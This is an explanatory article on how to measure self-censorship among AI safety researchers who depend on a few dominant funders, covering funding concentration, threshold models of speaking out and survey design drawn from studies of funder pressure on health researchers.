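# Measuring self-censorship among researchers who depend on a few AI funders

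## Who pays for AI safety research, and why silence is a concern

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the funding comes from a few philanthropies, the AI companies themselves and people whose wealth comes from those companies. Many researchers therefore study, and sometimes have reason to criticise, the organisations their income comes from. Self-censorship means withholding a criticism that one holds and thinks worth stating, because one expects to be penalised for it. It is hard to measure because an unstated criticism leaves no public trace, and silence can have several other causes.

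Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit concludes that a company's safety tests are too weak to support its public assurances. The researcher drafts an article about this but self-censors, leaving it unpublished because the nonprofit's main donor owns shares in the company and a grant renewal is due. Suppression, by contrast, requires an act by a funder or employer, such as the donor or the nonprofit's director blocking, delaying or altering the article. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee described such a process, in which policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications.

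Selection can reduce criticism before self-censorship becomes an issue. A funder may have turned the researcher down years ago because it found their critical outlook unpersuasive, so the article was never written. Where critics get fewer grants and jobs, criticism is rare even if nobody withholds it. The researcher may also have looked at the company's tests and found them adequate. Someone who reads only the published record can't tell either case from self-censorship.

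### What researchers depend on

Technical AI safety researchers study how AI models work internally (interpretability), try to make models do what people intend (alignment), and design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them (control). Others test models for dangerous abilities or study possible laws and treaties. They work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which pioneered much of control research, at evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and in university groups such as Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Many work at the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

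Higher pay draws researchers to AI companies. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Access to computing power also draws them, since training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. The top models are closed to everyone but their developers, so outsiders need the developer's consent to examine one before its release. Nonprofits offer more freedom, but US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and most of these groups rely on private donors. People move between all these kinds of organisation. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, two of the field's main funders.

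A researcher's dependence is how much of their income, career, computing or access to models relies on one funder or company. An evaluator can depend heavily on a company that doesn't pay it, for example if it can write its reports only when the company lets it test models early.

### Where the money comes from

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient. Good Ventures still has a say in what gets funded. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and gives some conservative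 policy groups as an example of a poor fit.

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting new people), with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Single grants have grown as well. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. Grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. To speed up grantmaking, Coefficient now requires only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated a typical grant to actively approve it.

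The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, also lists rough sums for the other funders. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
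| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $10M | no figure | Several donors |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Donors on an open platform |
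| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | no figure | Individual donors and other funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4M | Donors, Coefficient among them |

The 2025 column totals about $554 million, and Coefficient's $400 million is 72% of that. The $400 million is the sum of public grants listed under two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, so it misses unpublished grants and may include some that have little to do with AI. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead lowers its share to about 70%. The SFF's $34 million needs a smaller correction because it covers all SFF causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of it, or about $29 million, to AI.

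A comparison that Coefficient Giving made when appealing for more funders implies a far lower share. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, roughly $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That puts the field at $450–750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 would be 22–37%. The field total presumably covers more donors and kinds of work than the bulletin does, while the $168 million may leave out Coefficient's AI policy grants. Even so, the appeal described Coefficient and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Transformer reports more than $205 million since January 2024, counting grants to groups "navigating transformative AI", the name of one Coefficient programme.

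The narrower count is probably more useful for studying self-censorship, because it comes closer to the money a safety researcher could realistically apply for. None of these figures includes what companies spend on their own safety teams or what governments pay.

If the forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56% even though its giving will more than double. The forecasts are uncertain because Longview's $350 million is extrapolated from half a year, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far. Manifund, which keeps an updated version of the list, says the foundation's priorities are life sciences, "AI resilience", and civil society and philanthropy. Resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's expected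 share is about 65%.

Coefficient Giving also influences money that it does not control. It advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant sums to AI safety, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures. A researcher who loses Coefficient's good opinion may also lose some of those donors, even though any list of funders would show them as separate sources.

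### The single-buyer argument

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. AI safety has more than one funder, as the table shows, but the number of funders is a poor test of how free a recipient is. A nonprofit's freedom depends on whether another funder could take over as its main source if the present one left. A dominant funder is one whose money many recipients could not replace if it withdrew.

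By that test, the position in 2025 was poor. The other funders in the bulletin together gave about $154 million, less than Coefficient has since granted to Resolution alone. Redwood's new grant comes to about $35 million a year, roughly what the SFF gave to all its causes in 2025. If an organisation of that size lost Coefficient's funding, it could carry on as before only if several other funders dropped most of their existing recipients.

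A nonprofit in this position has good reason to consider what Coefficient will think before it plans or publishes anything, even if nobody threatens it. Two grantmakers may decide whether its grant is renewed, and it cannot know how much a public criticism would affect their decision. Withholding one article would do it little harm, while losing the grant might force it to close. A cautious director could therefore decide against publishing even if the grantmakers would not mind the article.

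Concentrated funding causes other problems that make the missing criticism more valuable. When one funder dominates, the whole field shares its blind spots. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to act on the view that AI progress was raising the returns to technical safety work, and was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work. A dominant funder can also disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX backed a fund that made roughly $30 million of grants to AI safety projects in 2022, but the fund closed within a year of its launch when FTX went bankrupt that November.

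By this reasoning, the field would benefit more from a second funder of Coefficient's size than from Coefficient doubling in size. A grantee who fell out with one funder could apply to the other, and each funder could point out the other's mistakes.

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a large new funder would probably hire them away from existing funders, and its early grants would probably be worse. If it recruited people with the same training and outlook, it would add money but not much of a second opinion. Two funders also sometimes pay for the same work without knowing it, and preventing that takes time from both.

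A more serious worry is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs funding from only the most optimistic one. If each funder independently had a 10% chance of misjudging such a project and backing it, the chance that at least one would back it is 19% with two funders and 65% with ten. This danger is easy to imagine in AI safety, where research meant to reduce a risk can speed up the technology behind it.

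Supporters of a second funder can answer that they want a handful of large professional funders who discuss their decisions with each other, and that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake. This is a fair answer to the worry about harmful projects, but it has a drawback for self-censorship, because funders who discuss projects will also discuss the people who run them. A researcher who annoyed one funder could expect the others to hear about it, and would lose much of the freedom that a second funder was supposed to bring.

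### Reasons to expect less silence

Researchers who depend on a funder have a motive to keep quiet, but they may have no criticism to withhold. Philanthropic funders and their grantees in AI safety mostly share a worry about advanced AI, and many took up the work because of it. A grantee who agrees with the funder on most things withholds nothing by not criticising it. A philanthropy that wants to reduce the risks of AI also has a different interest from a company paying for tests of its own product, because the philanthropy gains from research that finds a dangerous flaw in a model. This argument is much weaker for research inside AI companies, where the flaw is in something the employer sells.

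Coefficient has also invited disagreement. In its appeal for more funders, it wrote that others could "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and when it was called Open Philanthropy, its website had an anonymous feedback form. Neither is strong evidence, because a form is easy to put up and an invitation does not show how a funder treated the people who accepted it. The admission about technical safety work is somewhat stronger evidence, because the funder could have left that specific error unmentioned.

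Funded criticism does exist. One Transformer article describes a tight circle of donors around the field, warns that groupthink may pass for truth there, and names Coefficient as Transformer's primary funder. But this is a single case, and the article criticizes the habits of a whole community. A grantee who attacked a particular decision by Coefficient would be taking a bigger risk.

Some recipients protect themselves against losing a funder. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, and that it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help. An organisation that gets 40% of its budget from Coefficient could survive losing that money, though painfully, but one that gets 80% probably could not. However, a nonprofit that caps Coefficient's share at half its income must turn down a dollar from Coefficient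 for every dollar it loses from other donors.

### Anthropic's shares and the next donors

The remaining reason for optimism is that far more money may be coming, much of it from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The field's older donors already have ties to the company. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit that has since become Macroscopic, invested in its first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn's policy has been, roughly, to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so the amount available for grants rises and falls with the value of those companies. Moskovitz was also an early investor. A spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). The transfer removes their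 private gain, but the nonprofit's stake is still worth more when Anthropic does well.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that would roughly equal Coefficient's expected AI grants for 2026. Employees will also have money to give, and the company matches their gifts of equity with its own shares. Many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027, so little of this wealth has reached anyone yet.

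In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares are worth about $75 billion at the offering's valuation. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The announcement offers little specifically for outside safety researchers. Its examples are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces, and it describes safety research as work Anthropic does internally.

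Nobody knows how much of the founders' and employees' money will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups also hope to receive some of it. Coefficient expects to grow, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

The new donors would be closer to the subject of the research than Tuna and Moskovitz are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single share, held by a company of the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust elects the majority of the board. Because the founders' share has no economic rights, they can give away most of their wealth and keep those votes. Some of the largest donors to AI safety could then be running one of the companies that safety researchers evaluate.

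Whether the new money makes researchers freer to speak therefore depends on whom they want to criticise. Researchers who think Coefficient backs the wrong research could say so at less risk, because they would have other places to apply. Those who want to criticise Anthropic might also find more donors, but a larger proportion of those donors would hold Anthropic shares, work there or run it.

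## Deciding what to count as withheld criticism

Suppose hardly any AI safety researchers publicly criticise the field's largest funder in a given year. Self-censorship, suppression, selection and agreement could each explain this, or researchers may have given the funder their criticism privately.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a study needs more evidence than a shortage of public criticism to tell them apart. The table lists what a study should find if each one were the main cause and people answered surveys honestly.

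| Explanation | In a survey | In anonymous comments | In publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Few people hold a serious criticism, however well the survey protects them | Little criticism, and no harsher than under real names | Independent researchers with the same evidence criticise the funder just as rarely |
| Private criticism | Many hold a criticism and have told the funder | Mostly points the funder has already heard | Little criticism, but the funder changes course or admits mistakes |
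| Suppression | People report that a funder or employer blocked, delayed or altered their work | Accounts of particular incidents, perhaps with drafts or emails | Papers appear late, milder than their drafts or not at all, mostly from certain employers |
| Self-censorship | Many hold a criticism and give fear as their reason for not stating it | More criticism, and harsher, than under real names | Researchers criticise less while they depend on the funder and more once they stop |
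| Selection | Current grantees hold few criticisms, while rejected applicants and people who left hold many | Most criticism comes from outside the funded group | Grantees criticised little even before their first grant |

Selection and self-censorship are the easiest to confuse, because both make funded researchers as a group less critical than independent ones. A study can separate the two effects, at least in principle, by following the same people before, during and after a grant, but not by comparing the groups at a single moment.

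Personal testimony is of limited help with selection because applicants can misjudge why they were rejected. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) points out that peer review is so subjective that scholars whose work deserved rejection may wrongly believe it was censored. A rejected grant applicant can make the same mistake. Applicants whose work was censored may also wrongly believe that it deserved rejection. Clark and colleagues describe a study in which ethics boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards cited problems such as small samples but applied those standards inconsistently, which an applicant could not have discovered from one rejection letter.

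One explanation can also lead to another. When a funder turns down applicants who doubt its worldview, that is selection, but grantees who hear about it learn that doubts can cost them funding, and may start to censor themselves. Dependence can also produce agreement. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, imagines two people under pressure from neighbours who think atheism is evil. Deborah remains an atheist and keeps quiet, while Hercule comes to share the neighbours' view. A researcher who adopted a funder's outlook over ten years of grants would resemble Hercule, and even a perfectly anonymous survey would record only agreement.

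### The withheld-criticism rate

The withheld-criticism rate is the share of people with a criticism worth stating who do not state it because they fear a penalty. In a hypothetical field of 200 researchers, 120 have such a criticism of the dominant funder. Thirty state it publicly, 50 keep quiet for harmless reasons and 40 keep quiet from fear. The rate is 40/120, or 33%.

Counting public critics gives 30 out of 200, or 15% of the field. That figure doesn't show why the other 170 are silent, and 80 of them have no criticism to make. Dividing the 40 who are afraid to state their criticism by the whole field gives 20%, but this figure depends on how many people disagree with the funder as well as on how many of them are afraid to say so. If the funder improved so much that only 60 people still held a criticism, and 20 of them were afraid to state it, the share of the whole field would halve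 to 10%, even though critics would be no freer than before. The withheld-criticism rate, which counts only people who hold a criticism, would still be 33%.

The researchers have to judge for themselves whether a criticism is worth stating, since nobody else knows what they think. This leaves out anyone who has lost confidence in their own judgement. Harriet, another of Elford's characters, has been called stupid so often that she believes she has nothing of value to say, and she would count among the 80.

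Softened criticism also complicates the count. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models dissent as a matter of degree, and people in the model who censor themselves often still speak, but only as strongly as the authority tolerates. A grantee who thinks the funder's whole strategy is dangerous but publishes only a complaint about its application forms has stated a criticism, so a yes-or-no question would put this person among the 30. A survey should therefore ask about the most serious criticism each person holds.

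The rate also covers only people who are still in the field, so selection can push it in either direction:

| | Original field | 20 public critics lose their grants and leave | The 40 fearful researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Hold a criticism | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| State it publicly | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Quiet for harmless reasons | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Quiet from fear | 40 | 40 | 0 |
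| Withheld-criticism rate | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| Public critics as a share of the field | 15% | 6% | 19% |

The last column is the worrying one because, if fear drives out everyone who feels it, a survey of those who remain will make the field look healthy. To avoid this, a study has to include people who left and applicants who never got in.

### Which silences count

Researchers often have good reasons to stay silent. The Council of Europe's *Self censorship in academia* lists four kinds of motive: fear of sanctions, a belief that speaking would change nothing, a wish to protect other people or a cause, and personal gain, such as avoiding extra work. An AI safety researcher might wait to describe a flaw in a company's model until the company has fixed it, because attackers could exploit it. Another might have promised confidentiality to a source, or might want better evidence first.

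A survey could sort these cases with the question "Would you have published this if you had been certain that nobody would lose money, work or access because of it?" Those who answer yes belong among the 40, and those who answer no among the 50.

The word "nobody" matters because the expected penalty may fall on someone other than the person who stays silent. A nonprofit director may keep quiet to protect 20 employees whose salaries come from the grant. The Council of Europe's list would put this generous motive under protecting others, but the director is still silent because of an expected penalty. Elford reaches a similar verdict about a dinner guest who hides his opinions so that hostile guests won't spoil a friend's birthday, because he is still giving in to a reaction that he considers illegitimate. Elford argues on such grounds against the philosopher J. P. Messina's distinction, which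 depends on whether people fear bad consequences for themselves.

Whether private criticism counts as withheld depends on why the researcher kept it private. Some researchers write to a grantmaker because a quiet conversation is more likely to change the grantmaker's mind, and their public silence is harmless. Others write privately because they think they would lose the grant if they published an article. They count as withholding because the rest of the field still doesn't know about their criticism.

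Many people will have mixed motives, and some will not know what they would have done. If 20 of the 50 harmless cases are doubtful in this way, the rate lies between 33% and 50%, and a study should report the whole range.

It would also help to ask what kind of penalty people expect. Elford compares two young academics who each drop a conference talk because they fear a bad reference. Julius expects his mentor to judge his argument sincerely and find it weak, while Aria expects her supervisor to mark her down out of contempt for conservatives. Elford finds Aria's silence more troubling because she is yielding to a standard she thinks has no place in a reference. Grantmakers, like mentors, are entitled to think less of someone who argues badly. Both kinds of silence fit the definition used here, but a funder would need to respond to them differently.

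Elford requires self-censorship to be voluntary, so a person who reasonably believes that speaking would destroy their career is not self-censoring in his sense. That may be right as philosophy, but it would make a poor measure, because leaving out silence caused by the most serious threats means the measured rate could fall as a funder became more frightening.

### A comparison target

People hesitate to criticise others even when they don't depend on them for funding. Clark and colleagues report that nearly all US scientists censor their empirical beliefs at least somewhat, and most of those scientists have never applied to an AI safety funder. A 33% rate of withheld criticism therefore doesn't show that funding is the cause.

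The obvious remedy is to ask the same researchers about a second organisation of similar size and influence that funds nobody in the field. Suppose 60 of the 200 have a criticism of it and six of those 60 keep quiet from fear, a rate of 10%. The rate for the funder is 33% (40 of the 120 researchers who have a criticism of it), which is 23 percentage points higher. This difference suggests that about 28 of the 40 keep quiet because of fears related to this funder in particular. The other 12 are about as many as one would expect to keep quiet about any prominent organisation.

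Political scientists have used the same kind of subtraction on a large scale. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) examines whether people under authoritarian governments are afraid to give their opinions in the World Values Survey. Shen and Truex took the share of "don't know" and "no answer" responses to three questions about the government, democracy and human rights. They then subtracted the share for three harmless questions, about trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. Without this step, they would have counted people who simply had no opinion as self-censoring.

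The average gap was 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. China had a consistently large gap, but most authoritarian samples were within the normal range for democracies, so Shen and Truex doubted that people there were widely faking support. Grantees who praise their funder could also turn out to be mostly sincere. However, the harshest governments don't allow such surveys, and the most secretive AI companies may not let their employees answer one.

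The democracies also had a gap, which shows why it is worth asking both questions of researchers who don't depend on the funder. If the rates among tenured professors with no grants from it were 15% for the funder and 10% for the comparison organisation, then five points of the gap among dependent researchers would have some other cause, perhaps the funder's prestige, and dependence could explain the remaining 18.

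The result depends on choosing a fair comparison. Shen and Truex looked for questions of similar difficulty, admitted that their choice was "inherently arbitrary", and repeated the analysis with other sets of questions. For AI safety, the second organisation should be about as well known and as open to serious criticism as the funder. It also shouldn't share staff or board members with the funder, since researchers might then fear both for the same reason. Few organisations will meet all these conditions, so it would be safer to use several.

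### How silence can hide widespread criticism

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known account of how a whole population can conceal what it thinks. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the public preference they convey to others. Preference falsification is conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. This goes further than self-censorship, since a grantee who falsifies a preference praises a strategy they think is bad instead of just saying nothing about it.

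In Kuran's model, a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that maximises

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x),

where R is the benefit to their reputation from being known to hold y, and N is the satisfaction of being true to themselves. Suppose that keeping quiet gives a grantee 6 units of reputation and 2 of integrity, while speaking gives 1 and 5. Silence wins by 8 to 6. If several colleagues then speak up and company makes criticism more respectable, speaking might bring 4 units of reputation. It now wins by 9 to 8, though the grantee's private opinion hasn't changed.

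Kuran argued that revolutions surprise people because those who dislike their government hide it, which misleads one another as well as outsiders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted in early 1978 that the Shah could be toppled. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran later gave the same explanation for the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Researchers who keep quiet about the same funder could likewise each believe that no one else shares their criticism.

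Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used the idea of a threshold to analyse riots, strikes and other choices. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten researchers all hold the same criticism, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with threshold 0 publishes, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the other nine stay silent. Then one of the two people with threshold 2 gets a secure job elsewhere and publishes regardless. There are now two critics, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2 to publish. That makes three, so the person with threshold 3 publishes too, and so on until all ten have spoken.

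One extra speaker has led eight others to speak. If fear explains the thresholds, the withheld-criticism rate has fallen from 90% to zero without anyone changing their mind about the funder. In Granovetter's own, starker example, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces a riot by a whole crowd of 100 to a single rioter. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. He also expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, and a researcher with only one possible funder resembles the teachers without tenure.

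Such sudden swings depend partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people stray a little from their thresholds, sometimes joining early or failing to join. Small gaps in the thresholds then mattered much less, and groups with too few people willing to go first sometimes got started anyway. In a research field, a careless remark on a podcast might be enough to start open criticism.

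Kuran ignores the effect of one person's stance on the outcome because it is negligible among millions. AI safety is a field of a few hundred people, so one good article might change a funder's policy, which gives researchers a reason to speak that his model leaves out. But the tenth article making the same criticism adds little, so some people will stay quiet because others have already made the point.

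A survey could ask people how many colleagues would have to speak before they did, and how many they think share their criticism. Publishing the answers might change how willing researchers are to speak. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone supports the government as long as they expect less than 20% to oppose it, and evidence that the true figure is higher sets off a revolution. Learning that 60% of researchers privately hold a criticism could encourage some of them to state it, but learning that a third of those are afraid to do so might frighten the rest.

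### Telling fear from a real risk of penalty

The withheld-criticism rate measures what people expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Elford gives the example of Nathan, a student who hears believable but false stories that professors mark down certain political opinions, and so hides his own. His silence is still a loss, but punishing the professors would not end it.

A grantee's fear depends on how likely they think a loss is and how large it would be. Someone who believes they have a 20% chance of losing a $500,000 grant perceives an expected loss of $100,000, but if the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is only $10,000. Researchers can use a survey to measure the believed probability, but they need evidence about how the funder behaves to find the true one.

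The simplest evidence is what happened to people who spoke. Suppose a funder renewed grants for 24 of 30 public critics (80%) and for 90% of similar grantees who kept quiet. The gap could reflect a penalty, but it amounts to only three renewals. If everyone's true chance of renewal were 90%, a group of 30 would do at least this badly about 7% of the time. The critics are also unrepresentative, because people with savings, tenure or other funders are more likely to speak, and a funder may treat them more carefully than it would treat someone with no alternative.

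An absence of punished critics proves even less, as the model by Daymude and colleagues makes clear. When the authority sees every act of dissent and the penalty is the same for all offences, a person speaks their mind only if

β(δ − τ) > ψ.

Here δ is how critical a researcher wants to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, τ is how much criticism the authority tolerates, β is the researcher's boldness and ψ is the penalty. Suppose two researchers both want to criticise at a level of 0.8, and the funder tolerates 0.2. With a penalty of 1, a researcher with boldness 2 speaks and is punished, because 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, which exceeds the penalty. A researcher with boldness 1.5 gets 0.9 and holds back. If the funder raises the penalty to 1.3, both hold back. A funder that has punished nobody could therefore be tolerant, or could be one that everybody fears. The model assumes that the authority dislikes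 dissent. This may be untrue of a philanthropy that asks for criticism, but grantees who doubt that the request is sincere will behave as if the assumption were true.

Better evidence would come from the people who make funding decisions. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* measured how much professors held back on controversial conclusions and how much they wanted to discourage research into them. A similar study could ask grantees what they expect to happen to critics, and ask grantmakers whether they would mark a critic down. Grantmakers may not admit to this, or even notice that they do it. A stronger test, modelled on the ethics-board study, would give grantmakers proposals that differ only in whether the applicant has publicly criticised the funder. If the critics' proposals scored as well as the others, the funder could publish the result, which would give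 grantees better evidence than an invitation to disagree.

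## Asking researchers directly

The simplest way to estimate the withheld-criticism rate is to ask researchers whether they have withheld criticism. But frightened researchers may give false answers. This causes sensitivity bias, the gap between what people report and what is true of them when a question feels risky to answer. They may also ignore the survey, which causes non-response bias if those who answer differ from those who don't.

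These errors can make researchers in a field seem either less or more afraid than they are. A survey can overstate fear if it attracts the people with the most to complain about. The size of the error depends a good deal on how the questions are worded, who receives them and who is asking.

### Writing the questions

Survey questions work better when they ask about a specific event in one named project, such as "Did anyone at the organisation that funded this paper ask you to remove or soften a finding?" Respondents can check their memory against old emails, and they are all answering about the same kind of event. A general question such as "Have you ever felt unable to criticise a funder?" is poor because one person will think of an awkward conversation and another of a report that never appeared. Someone with 20 years in the field has also had more occasions to feel that way than someone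 who joined last spring.

The survey should also separate what somebody did to the respondent from what the respondent chose to avoid. For a paper on AI safety, four questions might be enough:

| Question about the named paper | What a yes indicates |
|---|---|
| Did a funder, your employer or a company whose model you studied ask you to delay, change or drop any part of it? | Suppression, or an attempt at it |
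| While writing it, did you hold a criticism of any of them that you thought worth stating? | The person counts towards the withheld-criticism rate |
| Did you leave that criticism out or soften it, though nobody had asked you to? | Possible self-censorship |
| Would you have published it if you had been certain that nobody would lose money, work or access because of it? | Self-censorship, as opposed to doubt or tact |

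Suppose 100 authors answer. Eight report being asked to change something. Forty had a criticism, 20 of them left it out, and 12 of those 20 would have published it if it had been safe. The withheld-criticism rate is 12/40, or 30%. If three of the eight who got a request also left out a criticism, 25 of the 100 authors would answer yes to a single question about "pressure or holding back", and that 25% would measure neither suppression nor self-censorship.

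A question about a named paper roughly fixes the period it covers. Questions about a researcher's work in general need dates, such as "since January 2025", because people tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were. Without dates, it is also hard to tell whether a second survey two years later shows any change.

The researchers surveyed should come from a known list. Someone who writes to 300 authors knows how many did not reply and can look up where they work and who funded them, which isn't possible for people who ignore an open link on a forum. A list of published papers leaves out every project that a funder managed to stop. A list of grants would include those projects, though people who have since left the field might be hard to find.

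### Funder pressure on health researchers

McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) used a similar design in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*. They studied trials of programmes meant to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They found 208 eligible trials in 42 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The team wrote to each paper's corresponding author, then tried the other main authors if four weeks passed without an answer. It offered telephone interviews to people whose numbers it could find and an online form to the rest, and sent up to three reminders. It got responses for 104 trials, half of the total.

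The survey listed seven things the funder might have done. Authors could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially", and either of the last two counted as a yes.

| What the funder did | Authors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Was reluctant to see the findings published because they were unfavourable | 9 |
| Asked for conclusions that fitted its interests better | 6 |
| Delayed the findings until a more favourable time, such as after an election | 5 |
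| Tried to discredit members of the research team | 4 |
| Asked the author not to report unfavourable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged the author from presenting results to interested groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that would favour its interests | 2 |

Six of the 104 respondents skipped all seven questions. Eighteen of the other 98 (18%) reported at least one event. With so few answers, chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 12–27%.

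Funder reluctance, the most common event, is also the vaguest. McCrabb and colleagues did not ask what reluctance meant, so a funder that blocked a paper and one that sent a disappointed email would both count. The rate for the six more definite events would be 9% if the nine authors who reported reluctance had reported nothing else. But the 18 authors gave 32 yeses in total, so some of the nine probably reported other events too, which would make the rate higher.

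No author whose trial had only industry or only philanthropic funding reported any of the seven events. The rate was 28% for government agencies with other duties, such as health departments, and 19% for government bodies that only fund research. The absence of reports is weak reassurance about AI safety's philanthropies, because the percentages in the paper imply that only about six of these trials had purely industry or purely philanthropic money. If the true rate for them were also 18%, six trials would produce no reports about 30% of the time. If it were 39%, they would still produce none one time in 20.

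All seven questions concern acts by the funder, so the survey measures actual and attempted suppression. An author who dropped an unwelcome result before the funder saw it could truthfully answer "not at all" to all of them.

The list of published trials also left out any that a funder had blocked entirely. If funders had blocked 20 trials in addition to the 208 published, and 18% of the published trials had met with pressure, the overall rate would be about 26%. McCrabb and colleagues concluded that 18% was an underestimate, because blocked trials were missing and because some authors may have been afraid to answer honestly even in confidence.

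### The people who do not reply

Half of the authors did not respond, so McCrabb and colleagues calculated the range of possible rates. If none of the 104 missing authors had experienced pressure, the rate would be 18/208, or 9%. If all of them had, it would be (18 + 104)/208, or 59%. The upper figure should be slightly higher, because it counts the six people who skipped the questions as having answered no. If they had experienced pressure too, the rate would be 128/208, or 62%.

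The distance between such bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer. If 90% of the people on a survey's list respond, non-response can make the result wrong by at most ten percentage points, however much the people who didn't answer differ from those who did. If only 50% respond, the bounds are 50 points apart and rule out very little.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If the 110 people without an answer were half as likely as the others to have faced pressure, the overall rate would be 14%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 28%. This range is more useful than 9–59%, but only if there is some reason to believe the assumptions.

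Because McCrabb and colleagues surveyed a known list of authors, they could compare the trials of those who replied with the trials of those who did not. The trials of those who did not reply were more often North American (53% against 34%) and more often had money from government agencies with other duties (49% against 39%). Those agencies had the highest rate of reported pressure, so the people who did not reply may have had slightly more to report, though the comparison does not measure how frightened they were.

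Fear can reduce the number of replies to a survey. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, regularly surveys scientists who work for the federal government. Its *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* discusses a year when only 6.9% replied, compared with the usual 15–20% in earlier surveys, and lists fear as a possible reason. Some scientists wrote to check that the survey was genuine and the link safe to click, so ordinary caution about strange emails could also explain part of the drop.

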